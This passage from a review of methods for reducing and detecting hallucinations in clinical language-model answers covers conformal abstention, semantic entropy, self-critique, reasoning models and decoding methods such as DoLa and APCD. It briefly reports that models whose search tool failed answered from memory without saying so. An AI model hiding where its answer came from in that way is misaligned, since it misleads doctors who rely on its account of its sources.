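Entropy and confidence scores are not probabilities that an answer is right, so someone has to choose the cutoff at which the model abstains. Conformal methods set this cutoff using a calibration set of questions with known answers, and provide a statistical guarantee for it.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) use a conformal method that gives each multiple-choice question a set of plausible answers. Each calibration question receives a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct option. The cutoff is the value that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. If the cutoff is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. A set with one option suggests confidence, and a set with four suggests that the system should decline to answer.

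Wang and colleagues control selective risk directly. They try a series of thresholds on the calibration questions and count the errors among the answers that each threshold keeps. They then calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the limit they want to guarantee. If the limit is 10%, for example, a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would produce five or fewer errors in 100 answers about 6% of the time, so that result is weak evidence that the true rate is below the limit. It would produce ten or fewer errors in 200 answers less than 1% of the time, so that result is stronger evidence. They make the test stricter to allow for the number of thresholds they try, and from the thresholds that pass, they choose the one that answers the most questions.

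The first method guarantees that at least 90% of the answer sets contain the right answer, averaged over questions. The second guarantees, at a confidence level chosen in advance, that selective risk stays within the limit. Neither guarantee covers an individual answer or a particular group of patients. If 5% of a system's answers concerned pregnancy, the system could get half of those wrong and still have an overall selective risk below 5%. The guarantee also treats a wrong trial date and a fatal dose as equal errors, and any mistakes in the calibration answers carry over to it.

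Both methods assume that new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. The guarantee still holds if the measure of doubt is poor, but the system has to decline more questions to meet it.

### Results on biomedical and clinical questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including the biomedical set BioASQ. They scored each measure by AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, against 0.698 for the probability the model assigned to its answer being "True" and 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models are now old, but the measures ranked similarly across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

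Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) ran a more clinical test in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women’s Health using Semantic Entropy*, using questions from the membership exams of the UK's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. They removed the answer options and had GPT-4o answer more than 1,600 questions ten times each. The questions came from a private database, so the model was unlikely to have memorised them. GPT-4o got about half of them right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.62 for perplexity. Its AUROC was slightly higher on the first exam, which mainly tests knowledge (0.77), than on the second, which tests clinical reasoning (0.73).

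Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.2 reduced the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.76 to 0.71 and left accuracy almost unchanged. This fits the earlier finding that a low temperature can hide uncertainty. A hospital that wants consistent answers could show the user a low-temperature answer and sample other answers at a higher temperature in the background to measure uncertainty.

Three specialists also graded the answers to 105 of the questions. By their grading, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97, but this figure is hard to trust. The clustering was fully correct for only 30% of the questions. When all ten answers fell into one cluster, the specialists' grades gave an accuracy of 90% for the answer taken from the largest cluster and 57% for the answer with the lowest perplexity. These figures should be almost equal, since answers in the same cluster are supposed to mean the same thing.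 The result from the full exams is more reliable, even though a language model did the grading.

The percentages imply that only 21 of the 105 questions produced a single cluster. A system that answered only when all ten samples agreed would therefore have had 20% coverage and, using the 90% figure, a selective risk of about 10%.

*MedHallu* tested a simpler method, which was to tell the model that it could say "not sure" when judging whether a supplied answer was hallucinated. F1 here penalises both missed hallucinations and false alarms:

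| Model | F1 when forced to judge | F1 with "not sure" allowed | Share of items judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 79.5 | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.9 | 76.2 | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3 | 69.3 | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.4 | 66.0 | 98.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.7 | 66.6 | 98.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (medical) | 48.4 | 48.8 | 99.7% |

GPT-4o left two-thirds of the items undecided for only a modest gain of 5.8 points, and even that gain may not come from declining. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B gained 14.6 points and GPT-4o mini gained 5.9 although they declined fewer than 2% of the items, so the new prompt must have changed how they judged the rest. It may have also changed how GPT-4o judged the items it did decide.

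Giving GPT-4o the passage containing the relevant facts raised its score from 73.7 to 87.7 when it had no option to decline questions. The models received the right passage every time, which real retrieval cannot guarantee, but the result suggests that a system should usually search for evidence before declining to answer.

### Questions with a missing answer or missing details

Researchers can also test abstention by removing something a question needs. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Accuracy fell for all six models tested, including DeepSeek-R1 (from 92.65% to 83.82%), o3-mini (from 95.59% to 79.41%) and Llama-3.3-70B (from 80.88% to 42.65%).

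The drop shows that a high exam score can depend on having the right answer in the list. Its relevance to abstention is less clear, because "None of the other answers" was itself an answer that earned a point. The models may also have learned from other exams that this option is rarely correct. Still, a doctor who asks a model to choose among three diagnoses may have left out the right one, and Llama's result suggests that Llama would often pick one of the three anyway.

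Machcha and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1-mini delete details needed to answer questions from MedQA and AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions. They also gave models an explicit option to abstain. Adding this option made models noticeably more uncertain, as measured by the size of their answer sets. Deleting the details without offering the option had much less effect. Worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step hardly changed how often the models abstained.

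Human annotators then reviewed a sample of the altered questions and judged that abstaining was medically appropriate in 77.55% of cases. The model abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. The annotators agreed with 71.43% of its abstentions. These figures do not support Machcha and colleagues' conclusion that the model rarely abstained unnecessarily. If the model had abstained at random, about 77.55% of its abstentions would have been appropriate, slightly more than the annotators found. If all three percentages describe the same cases, the model abstained on 13% of the questions that called for it and on 18% of those that did not. The percentages would fit a sample of only 49 cases, so the difference between 13% and 18% means little, but there is no sign that the model could tell which questions called for abstention.

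*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of questions, with 20 sets that include false premises, outdated facts and missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from the GPT-4o and o1 period. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. The models did worst on MediQ, a medical set, where they almost never abstained when they should have.

Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer made its answers more accurate but did not make it abstain more often, and it abstained less on one set of maths problems. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer left out, and the models sometimes made up the missing details.

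Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward is responsible, because it favours definite, correct answers. This is the L = 0 scheme again, in which a guess is never worse than declining. Machcha and colleagues saw a similar but much smaller effect in Qwen models, which abstained slightly less often with their reasoning mode switched on. However, the two reasoning models in the study by Bedi and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, handled the missing option best. This is probably because rejecting every listed option is still a definite conclusion, which reasoning training rewards, whereas a question with too little information requires the model to stop without one.

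These habits seem possible to change. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to decline when it isn't. Training methods such as CASAL try to make models use this kind of internal signal to refuse. In *AbstentionBench*, a system prompt that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models and caused few extra unnecessary refusals. Such a prompt is easy enough for any hospital to try first, although the models tested are no longer current.

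### Errors on which every sample agrees

If a model has learned a wrong dose thoroughly, it will give that dose in all ten samples. The semantic entropy will be 0, as it would be for a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help with such errors.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently, using general science and trivia questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 on other errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing. As models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the other errors became much less common, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased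 slightly. Checks based on agreement between samples may therefore catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in medicine. Their system takes eight answers from a small model and, if they differ, searches for evidence and tries again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 MedQA questions, 59% of the total. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of these (13.4%). On a harder, expert-level set, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

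They therefore added two checks for unanimous answers. The first compares the reasons given in the eight samples, on the theory that a well-founded answer will have the same justification each time. The second searches for evidence against the answer and asks the model again with that evidence in the prompt. When asked again, the model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its correct ones. The difference is useful, but at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change. Signals of this kind raised the AUROC on MedQA from 0.512 for agreement alone to 0.696.

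Wang and colleagues then used their conformal method to set a threshold for the unanimous answers, with a maximum selective risk of 15%. Averaged over 50 random splits of the data, the system answered 55.3% of these questions and got 9.0% of its answers wrong. At these rates, the system would stop about 63 of the 100 errors across all 746 questions and withhold about 270 correct answers. By the earlier rule, abstaining is worthwhile if one error does more harm than withholding about 4.3 correct answers, which seems likely for treatment decisions.

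The guarantee is less impressive than the result, because it only limits the error rate to 15%, and the unanimous answers had an error rate of 13.4% before any filtering. A group of answers with 15% errors is worth giving only if one error does less harm than about 5.7 correct answers do good. A hospital would probably want a much lower limit for questions about drug doses, and the system would then have to decline many more of them.

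A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B made self-consistent errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B did. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activations of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining this classifier with one for the first model raised the AUROC for detecting self-consistent errors by Llama-3.1-8B on science questions from 0.73 to 0.83, even though both classifiers had been trained on trivia. However, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped. A reliable guideline may be more useful than a second model for such questions.

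### Thresholds that no longer fit the questions

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on a harder set, even if the measure of doubt works equally well on both. In the example of 1,000 questions, the threshold let through about 71% of the right answers (570 of 800) and 15% of the wrong ones (30 of 200). If the hospital then used the system for rare diseases, where the model got only 400 of 1,000 questions right, the same pass rates would give 285 right answers and 90 wrong ones. Selective risk would rise from 5% to 24%, and the hospital would have to check the answers to detect the change.

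The rise from 13.4% to 79.0% in wrong unanimous answers shows how large such a shift can be between two medical exams. Real use is likely to differ from an exam in other ways, because doctors leave out details, patients describe symptoms in their own words, and guidelines change. Wang and colleagues state that they assume matching questions. Their system could answer about nine in ten of the unanimous questions once it had more calibration data from the same domain. A hospital would therefore need its own questions with verified answers, and would have to update them as practice changed.

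*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) tests a method designed to keep the error rate within a set limit at all times as questions arrive. The comparison covered eight benchmarks, four of them medical (MedQA, PubMedQA, MedNLI and HEAD-QA). Only the new method kept the error rate within every tested limit on every benchmark, so a published risk-control method may not keep errors within the limit on a hospital's own questions.

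### The cost of declining too often

The rule at the start of this section gave declining a score of 0, as if it did no harm. In a clinic, the question still needs an answer, and a clinician has to spend time finding it. If declining costs c points, answering is the better choice when

p > (L − c)/(1 + L)

With L = 9, a penalty of 1 for abstaining lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to 0.5. A high penalty is realistic in an emergency, when a doctor may need a probable answer now more than a certain one in an hour. The penalty also differs for a patient who has no clinician to ask.

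In the example, the model had answered 230 of the 400 declined questions correctly. Clinicians who look up declined questions and repeatedly find that the model was right may start to ignore the system's warnings or switch to a chatbot that always answers, which would cancel the safety gain. None of the tests described here measured how long clinicians took to answer the declined questions, or whether their answers were better than the model's.

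Partial answers can preserve useful information that would be lost if the model declined to answer at all. Huang describes a conformal method that splits a draft into claims and removes the least reliable ones until the rest meet a chosen standard of accuracy. A system could then give the once-weekly schedule for methotrexate in arthritis but withhold a dose for a patient whose kidney function is unknown. But the method removes uncertain claims regardless of their importance. If the model had low confidence in its claims about the drug's effects in pregnancy, the filter could delete the warning about birth defects, leaving an answer that is accurate but omits a serious risk.

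## Relying on stronger models that reason and check themselves

Some clinical answers state the relevant facts correctly but draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that was asked whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved between two dates. The model correctly gave the values as 9.0 and 11.6 g/dL, then concluded that the level had not improved. Searching for more documents would not have prevented this error, because the model already had both values.

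Supporters of stronger models argue that most clinical hallucinations are failures of reasoning like this one. If so, a large general model that works through a case before answering should prevent more errors than any addition to a weak model. It would also avoid the side effects of those additions, such as answers based on irrelevant passages.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Step-by-step prompting, also called chain-of-thought prompting, means asking a model to write out its reasoning. The simplest version adds "Let's think step by step" to the question. An intermediate result the model writes down can then influence the rest of its answer. In the haemoglobin case, the line "11.6 is higher than 9.0" would have made the wrong conclusion less likely.

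Developers train reasoning models to work through problems and check their answers without a special prompt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the reasoning view. It tested seven general models and four medically specialised ones on seven tasks covering medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. An earlier version used the Med-HALT tests, which include asking models for the web address of a PubMed article from memory.

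The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the specialised ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. Step-by-step prompting significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. With Gemini-2.5 Pro, the share of correct responses rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to errors in causal or temporal reasoning, such as the order of events, rather than missing knowledge.

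That last figure is weaker support for the reasoning view than it looks. It describes the remaining errors, which may differ from the errors a model makes in ordinary use. It also depends on the questions asked. In the German cancer benchmark, models without the guideline made up its recommendation grades. They could not have worked out the correct grades by reasoning. Developers have since replaced the models that Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested, so the error rates are out of date.

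Step-by-step prompting has also hurt performance in other studies. When Pawlik and Deniziak told six open models to reason like a physician, accuracy fell in all six. Liao and colleagues tried two versions of a step-by-step prompt on five small models answering questions about hospital records. Asking for the evidence first helped only Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 92.4% to 93.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 89.1% to 86.5%. Asking for the conclusion before the explanation helped Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek model by less than two points each.

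An explanation written after the answer cannot have improved it. Qwen3 and DeepSeek can reason before they start the visible answer, so the small gains may come from the prompt's effect on that earlier reasoning, or from chance. Step-by-step prompting probably helps most when the model can reason correctly and the question requires several steps.

### Medical specialisation

Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that safety comes from the reasoning ability and broad knowledge that models gain in large-scale training, rather than from narrow medical training. However, their general and medical models differed in more than specialisation. The medical models in the earlier version were adaptations of LLaMA, two of them with 13 billion parameters, while the general ones included the leading commercial models of the time. Comparing one model before and after medical training would be a fairer test.

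Some results favour specialised training. Wizwand's *Hallucination Suppression on HealthBench Hallu*, a leaderboard with results from February 2026, includes Baichuan-M3, a large medical model from China. The share of refuted claims in its answers was 4.68% without training aimed at factual accuracy and 2.45% with it, compared with 2.37% for GPT-5.2. This suggests that a large specialised model can match a strong general one if its developers train it for accuracy, rather than only on more medical text.

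Specialised products for clinicians have not shown a clear advantage either. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared such products with general models. In the 2026 journal version, as reported in heise online's *Medicine*, the general models Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude scored 97.4%, 94.2% and 90.2% on MedQA, while the clinical products OpenEvidence and UpToDate's assistant scored 89.6% and 88.4%. These are exam scores, so they are weak evidence about how often a system invents content. They also do not show that searching the literature hurts performance, because the products may use weaker models.

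### How a model checks its own answer

In self-critique, the model drafts an answer, looks for errors in the draft, and revises the answer if it finds any. Some systems then compare the two versions and keep the draft if the revision looks worse.

A revision can also spoil a correct answer. If a model is right on a share a of the questions, and the check corrects a share f of its wrong answers but ruins a share b of its right ones, accuracy changes by

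(1 − a)f − ab

If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a check corrects 30% of its errors but makes 2% of its correct answers wrong, accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points (3.0 − 1.8). If the model answers 98% correctly, the same check lowers accuracy by about 1.4 points. A stronger model therefore needs a more selective check, because it has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers that the check could change.

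At the rates Wang, Wang and Yang measured, a model with 87% accuracy would correct two or three answers in 100 but make three to five correct answers wrong if it adopted every change it made after seeing evidence against its answer. Wang and colleagues instead used the changes as a warning sign, which is safer.

Huang points out a more basic problem, which is that the draft and the critique rely on the same memory, so a model that has learned a wrong dose will probably fail to flag it. Self-critique is better suited to questions about a document in the prompt, because the model can reread the document and find details it missed the first time.

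In some tests, current models are good at recognising errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* lists the MedHallu test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models. But another language model wrote its false answers, so a model may spot them easily because it would never have made those errors, and still miss its own.

### Self-critique on hospital records

Liao and colleagues tested self-critique on 962 questions about hospital discharge summaries. They first collected errors from BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. GPT-4o compared BioMistral-7B's answers with clinician-verified reference answers and marked 348 (36.2%) wrong.

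GPT-4o then sorted the wrong answers into overlapping categories, labelling 98.0% as containing factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as citing fabricated sources. Liao and colleagues conclude that most of the hallucinations came from failing to combine evidence in the records. This is plausible, but the test made it likely because the records contained the answers, so a lack of medical knowledge could rarely be the main cause. BioMistral can also read only about 4,000 tokens at once, so the records may not have fit. This may explain part of the fall in its accuracy from 74.1% with one discharge summary to 38.9% with three.

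To check GPT-4o's verdicts, three medical students reviewed 100 of the answers. The students agreed only weakly (kappa = 0.287), mainly because a first-year student was much stricter than the other two. GPT-4o's verdict matched the majority's on 94 answers. This match supports GPT-4o's verdicts more than its explanations. In one case, BioMistral invented both the cause of a patient's fracture and the operation. GPT-4o correctly marked the answer wrong, but its explanation relied on how doctors usually treat such fractures rather than on the patient's record.

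In the self-critique, a model answered a question and then looked for the most important error in its answer. If it found one, the system retrieved an example from a patient with a similar discharge summary, and the model wrote a new answer of two or three sentences. The system kept the original answer if a final check suggested that the new one contained more errors.

Liao and colleagues also corrected the accuracy figures for GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge. The table shows accuracy before and after self-critique, with and without that correction:

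| Model | GPT-4o's verdicts | Published corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 53.8% → 50.8% | 48.1% → 50.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion parameters | 76.9% → 81.9% | 76.9% → 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.1% → 90.1% | 92.1% → 94.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.7% → 92.6% | 91.6% → 92.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.4% → 93.4% | 96.3% → 98.0% |

The published correction formula reproduces the corrected figures for the original answers but not for self-critique. For self-critique, it turns DeepSeek's 81.9% into 83.1%, not the published 85.9%, and Qwen2.5's 92.6% into 96.5%, not the published 92.8%. The correction is also very uncertain because it rests on only 13 answers that the students judged wrong, two of which GPT-4o had accepted.

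The four general models still improve in both columns, and Liao and colleagues report statistically significant gains for DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen2.5. Examples of good answers or past mistakes did little on their own, so the critique probably contributed something. But the comparison did not include a second attempt without a critique, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from trying again.

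BioMistral could not critique its own answers, and often wrote unrelated biomedical text when asked to find errors in them. Replacing it with Qwen3 made the largest difference in the table, raising accuracy by almost 39 points as judged by GPT-4o. Self-critique raised accuracy by at most five points and roughly tripled the time per answer for most of the models. All five models ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a hospital could switch from BioMistral to Qwen3 without buying new hardware.

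### Error rates of newer models on health questions

Figures that OpenAI published for the GPT-5 generation in 2025 help separate the effect of reasoning from other improvements. The first column of results gives the rate of inaccuracies in difficult HealthBench conversations, and the second gives the error rate in urgent situations:

| Model | Long reasoning before answering | Inaccuracies | Errors in urgent situations |
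|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 11.1% | 18.5% |
| o3 | Yes | 12.9% | 3.4% |
| GPT-5 main | No | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 thinking | Yes | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Reasoning helped within the GPT-5 generation, where the thinking version had fewer than half as many inaccuracies as the main version. But GPT-5 main, which answered without long reasoning, was far more accurate than the older reasoning models o1 and o3. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from other changes in training. These results support relying on stronger models, but not the idea that reasoning is what makes them safer.

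Accuracy has continued to improve in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports tests on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, in which a language model with web access checked the answers for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than that of GPT-5.5 Instant, the previous default in ChatGPT. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well on these prompts but reduced errors by only about 30% on two other sets. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had flagged errors by earlier models, especially when it had little time to reason.

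These tests use prompts chosen to cause errors, so they don't measure how often a model hallucinates in ordinary health conversations. A relative reduction also doesn't show how much risk remains, since a 60% fall could be from 5% to 2% or from 50% to 20%. The high-stakes set combines medicine with law and finance, so the improvement in medicine alone could be larger or smaller.

The evidence from HealthBench is less clear. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on the original test, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI considers that test close to its ceiling for the strongest models. On HealthBench Professional, which covers questions from clinicians, Astra scored 64.7 and Sol scored 60.5. OpenAI adjusts scores on both tests for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. The improvement is probably real, but the scores measure useful content as well as accuracy, and Farrow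 and colleagues found that the original HealthBench often missed a planted wrong dose.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, in live use, automatic monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer health answers than two months earlier. The sample is very large, because more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, but the comparison is less controlled than an experiment. OpenAI released a new default model during that period, but users' questions and other parts of the product could have changed too. The monitors can also miss fluent errors that a specialist would notice.

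### Separating the model from its sources

Current chatbots often combine a model with web search. If such a system hallucinates less than its predecessor, the model may know more, search more often, or make better use of what it finds. OpenAI's comparison of live answers does not separate these causes. A hospital that blocks web access to protect patient data could therefore see less improvement than the published figures suggest.

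The cleanest test gives the same model the same prompt with and without sources. Gonehal, Wen and Novey, in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*, propose reporting the share of a model's hallucinations that the supplied evidence removes. If h₀ is the hallucination rate without evidence and h₁ the rate with it, this share is

(h₀ − h₁) / h₀

Suppose 13% of each model's claims are unsupported when two models have the patient's record. Without the record, the rate rises to 65% for the first model but stays at 13% for the second, so the index is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second. The second model may be writing what is usually true of such patients without using the record, which would be dangerous for an unusual patient.

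By the same calculation, access to the guideline in the German cancer benchmark reduced the number of answers containing a hallucination by 86% for GPT-5 and by 89% for the much smaller Mistral model. GPT-5 therefore depended on the guideline almost as much as Mistral did, at least for details that it had not memorised.

Search can also fail, and a model may then answer from memory with no indication of this in the answer. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally require a search but made the search tool unavailable, then counted how often the final answer left this out. At the highest reasoning setting, this happened ten times as often with GPT-5.6 Sol as with GPT-6 Astra. The tasks were not specifically medical, but a doctor who expects a current guideline needs to know when an answer came from memory.

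### Whether strong models still need additions

Most tests of decoding and steering used small open models, so nobody knows how much these methods would add to the strongest models. The benefit may be smaller, because some large models already resisted pressure from users without steering, and a more accurate model has fewer errors to correct. As with self-critique, any method that changes answers can also make correct answers wrong, and as accuracy rises, even a small rate of such changes can outweigh the benefit. However, a strong model's remaining errors may be ones that more reasoning cannot remove, and a method that brings in new information could still help with those.

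Retrieval is the best-tested exception, and whether it helps depends on the question. It made GPT-5.4 slightly less accurate on published cases but removed most of GPT-5's invented guideline details.

Hospitals that must keep patient data on their own computers may be unable to use the strongest commercial models, but open models sometimes score nearly as well. In 2025, OpenAI reported a HealthBench score of 57.6 for its open model GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 59.8 for its commercial model o3 and 32.0 for GPT-4o. GPT-OSS-120B needs much more memory than a consumer graphics card has. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B scored 42.5.

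A model with a good general score can still need documents. In the German benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B invented details when it did not have the guideline. The evidence favours a hospital in this position choosing the strongest model its computers can run and giving it the documents it needs. Self-critique needs few extra resources, so it is worth trying next, provided the hospital counts the correct answers it makes wrong as well as the errors it removes.

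## Whether gains on general truthfulness benchmarks carry over to clinical questions

ITI and DoLa are known in large part for their gains on TruthfulQA. A hospital considering either method needs to know whether those gains carry over to questions about doses and diagnoses.

Some researchers expect gains on general truthfulness benchmarks to carry over to clinical questions. They argue that a model represents the truth of a statement in much the same way whatever the subject, so researchers can find the signal for truth on convenient questions and use it on any subject. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) takes this position. It applies steering vectors learned on TruthfulQA to two sets of general-knowledge questions and concludes that the vectors capture "general real-world truth features".

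Others expect the gains to depend on the benchmark used for tuning. TruthfulQA's 817 questions mainly test whether a model avoids popular false answers. A direction learned from it might mostly capture a tendency to reject familiar claims. That would help a model avoid saying that cold weather causes colds, but it wouldn't help the model give the right dose of methotrexate for a patient with kidney failure. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or outdated, so methods tuned on it can also learn those errors.

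If the signal is general, tuning a method on TruthfulQA should improve clinical answers almost as much as tuning it on clinical questions. If the gains depend on the benchmark, they should shrink or reverse on other questions, and the best settings should differ between question sets.

### ITI and DoLa outside TruthfulQA

The first transfer test suggested that directions learned on TruthfulQA also help on other benchmarks. *Inference-Time Intervention* applied them to LLaMA-7B at the same strength on three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. On TruthfulQA itself, shifting the model's activations in random directions had almost no effect, so the learned directions carried some information.

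However, all three transfer tests were multiple choice. On the first two, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a false one that GPT-4 made up. *Steering When Necessary* also used multiple choice.

Zheng and colleagues had models write their answers, and the result for ITI was very different. In Llama-3-8B, ITI raised the share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 39.8% to 52.6%. But the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 65.4% to 53.1% on TriviaQA, from 33.1% to 21.7% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and from 37.9% to 26.5% on Natural Questions. The table gives the change from greedy decoding, in percentage points, for all three models:

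| Method and model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, Llama-2-7B | +0.7 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| ITI, Llama-2-13B | +0.8 | −5.3 | −13.0 | −5.6 |
| ITI, Llama-3-8B | +12.8 | −12.3 | −11.4 | −11.4 |
| DoLa, Llama-2-7B | −0.3 | +2.0 | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| DoLa, Llama-2-13B | −1.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| DoLa, Llama-3-8B | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +1.1 |

ITI scored higher than DoLa on TruthfulQA for every model, but DoLa did better in all nine comparisons on the other three tests. Chuang and colleagues had reported that DoLa raised TruthfulQA scores by 12 to 17 points with the original LLaMA models, while Zheng and colleagues found almost no gain with newer versions trained for chat.

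The ITI losses may partly reflect the test setup, since the researchers used ready-made versions of the models with ITI built in and did not adjust its strength themselves. Steering can also change a model's wording, and exact matching penalises correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. However, a more lenient score based on shared words fell by similar amounts, so small differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole loss.

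DoLa's best settings also vary between benchmarks. Users have to choose a range of earlier layers for the comparison, usually by trying several ranges on sample questions. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) compared ranges for a variant of DoLa on TruthfulQA and on FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers factual continuations of Wikipedia and news text. The best range differed between the two benchmarks in five of six models. In LLaMA-65B, which has 80 layers, it was layers 60 to 79 for TruthfulQA and layers 2 to 19 for FACTOR. A hospital would therefore probably need clinical questions with verified answers to configure the method.

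### APCD and the medical exams

Zheng and colleagues built their own decoding method, adaptive path-contrastive decoding (APCD), and tested it on both general and medical questions. APCD starts with a single greedy draft. At each step, it takes the three most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates how evenly they are spread:

H′ = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3

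The result is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if all three are equal. When H′ reaches 0.95, APCD splits the draft into three, each continuing with a different token. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 give 0.94, so the decoder continues with one draft. Probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 give 0.97, so it splits the draft.

APCD then extends the three drafts in parallel. In each draft, it favours tokens that are more probable there than in the other drafts, which stops the drafts from converging on the same text. This contrast weakens as the drafts diverge and eventually switches off. APCD returns the draft with the lowest perplexity.

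On the general tests, APCD raised the TruthfulQA score by 4.8 to 9.5 points and exact matches on the other three sets by 1.8 to 4.1 points. For the medical tests, the researchers used II-Medical-8B, a medical model based on Qwen3-8B, which could write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning before choosing an option. These are its accuracies when an answer also had to follow the required format:

| Decoding method | NEJM | MedMCQA | MedQA | MedB-4 |
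|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 67.7% | 67.9% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| DoLa, upper layers | 11.2% | 17.4% | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| DoLa, lower layers | 70.3% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Contrastive search | 72.5% | 71.9% | 83.4% | 75.2% |
| APCD without the contrast | 76.3% | 73.9% | 84.7% | 75.0% |
| APCD | 76.6% | 75.3% | 85.0% | 76.0% |

DoLa with upper layers did worse than random guessing, which would score about 25% on a four-option exam. Its MedQA accuracy was still only 12.7% when GPT-4o mini extracted the answers regardless of format, so formatting errors cannot explain the result. Contrasting the layers probably damaged the text so badly that many responses contained no usable answer. In three of the models that Sakai and colleagues tested, the upper half of the layers was the best range for TruthfulQA but not for FACTOR. Copying a setting from TruthfulQA to a medical model could therefore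 severely reduce its accuracy, although the models in the two studies differ.

DoLa with lower layers improved both the strict and lenient scores on NEJM and MedMCQA. On MedQA it lowered the strict score but raised the lenient one from 82.8% to 84.5%. On MedB-4 it raised the strict score but lowered the lenient one.

APCD improved results on all four medical sets, but most of the gain came from branching. On MedQA, branching alone accounted for 5.5 of the 5.8 points, and the contrast added only 0.3. When the model used the contrast but was made to branch at the first token, MedQA accuracy fell to 71.2%, which is worse than greedy decoding.

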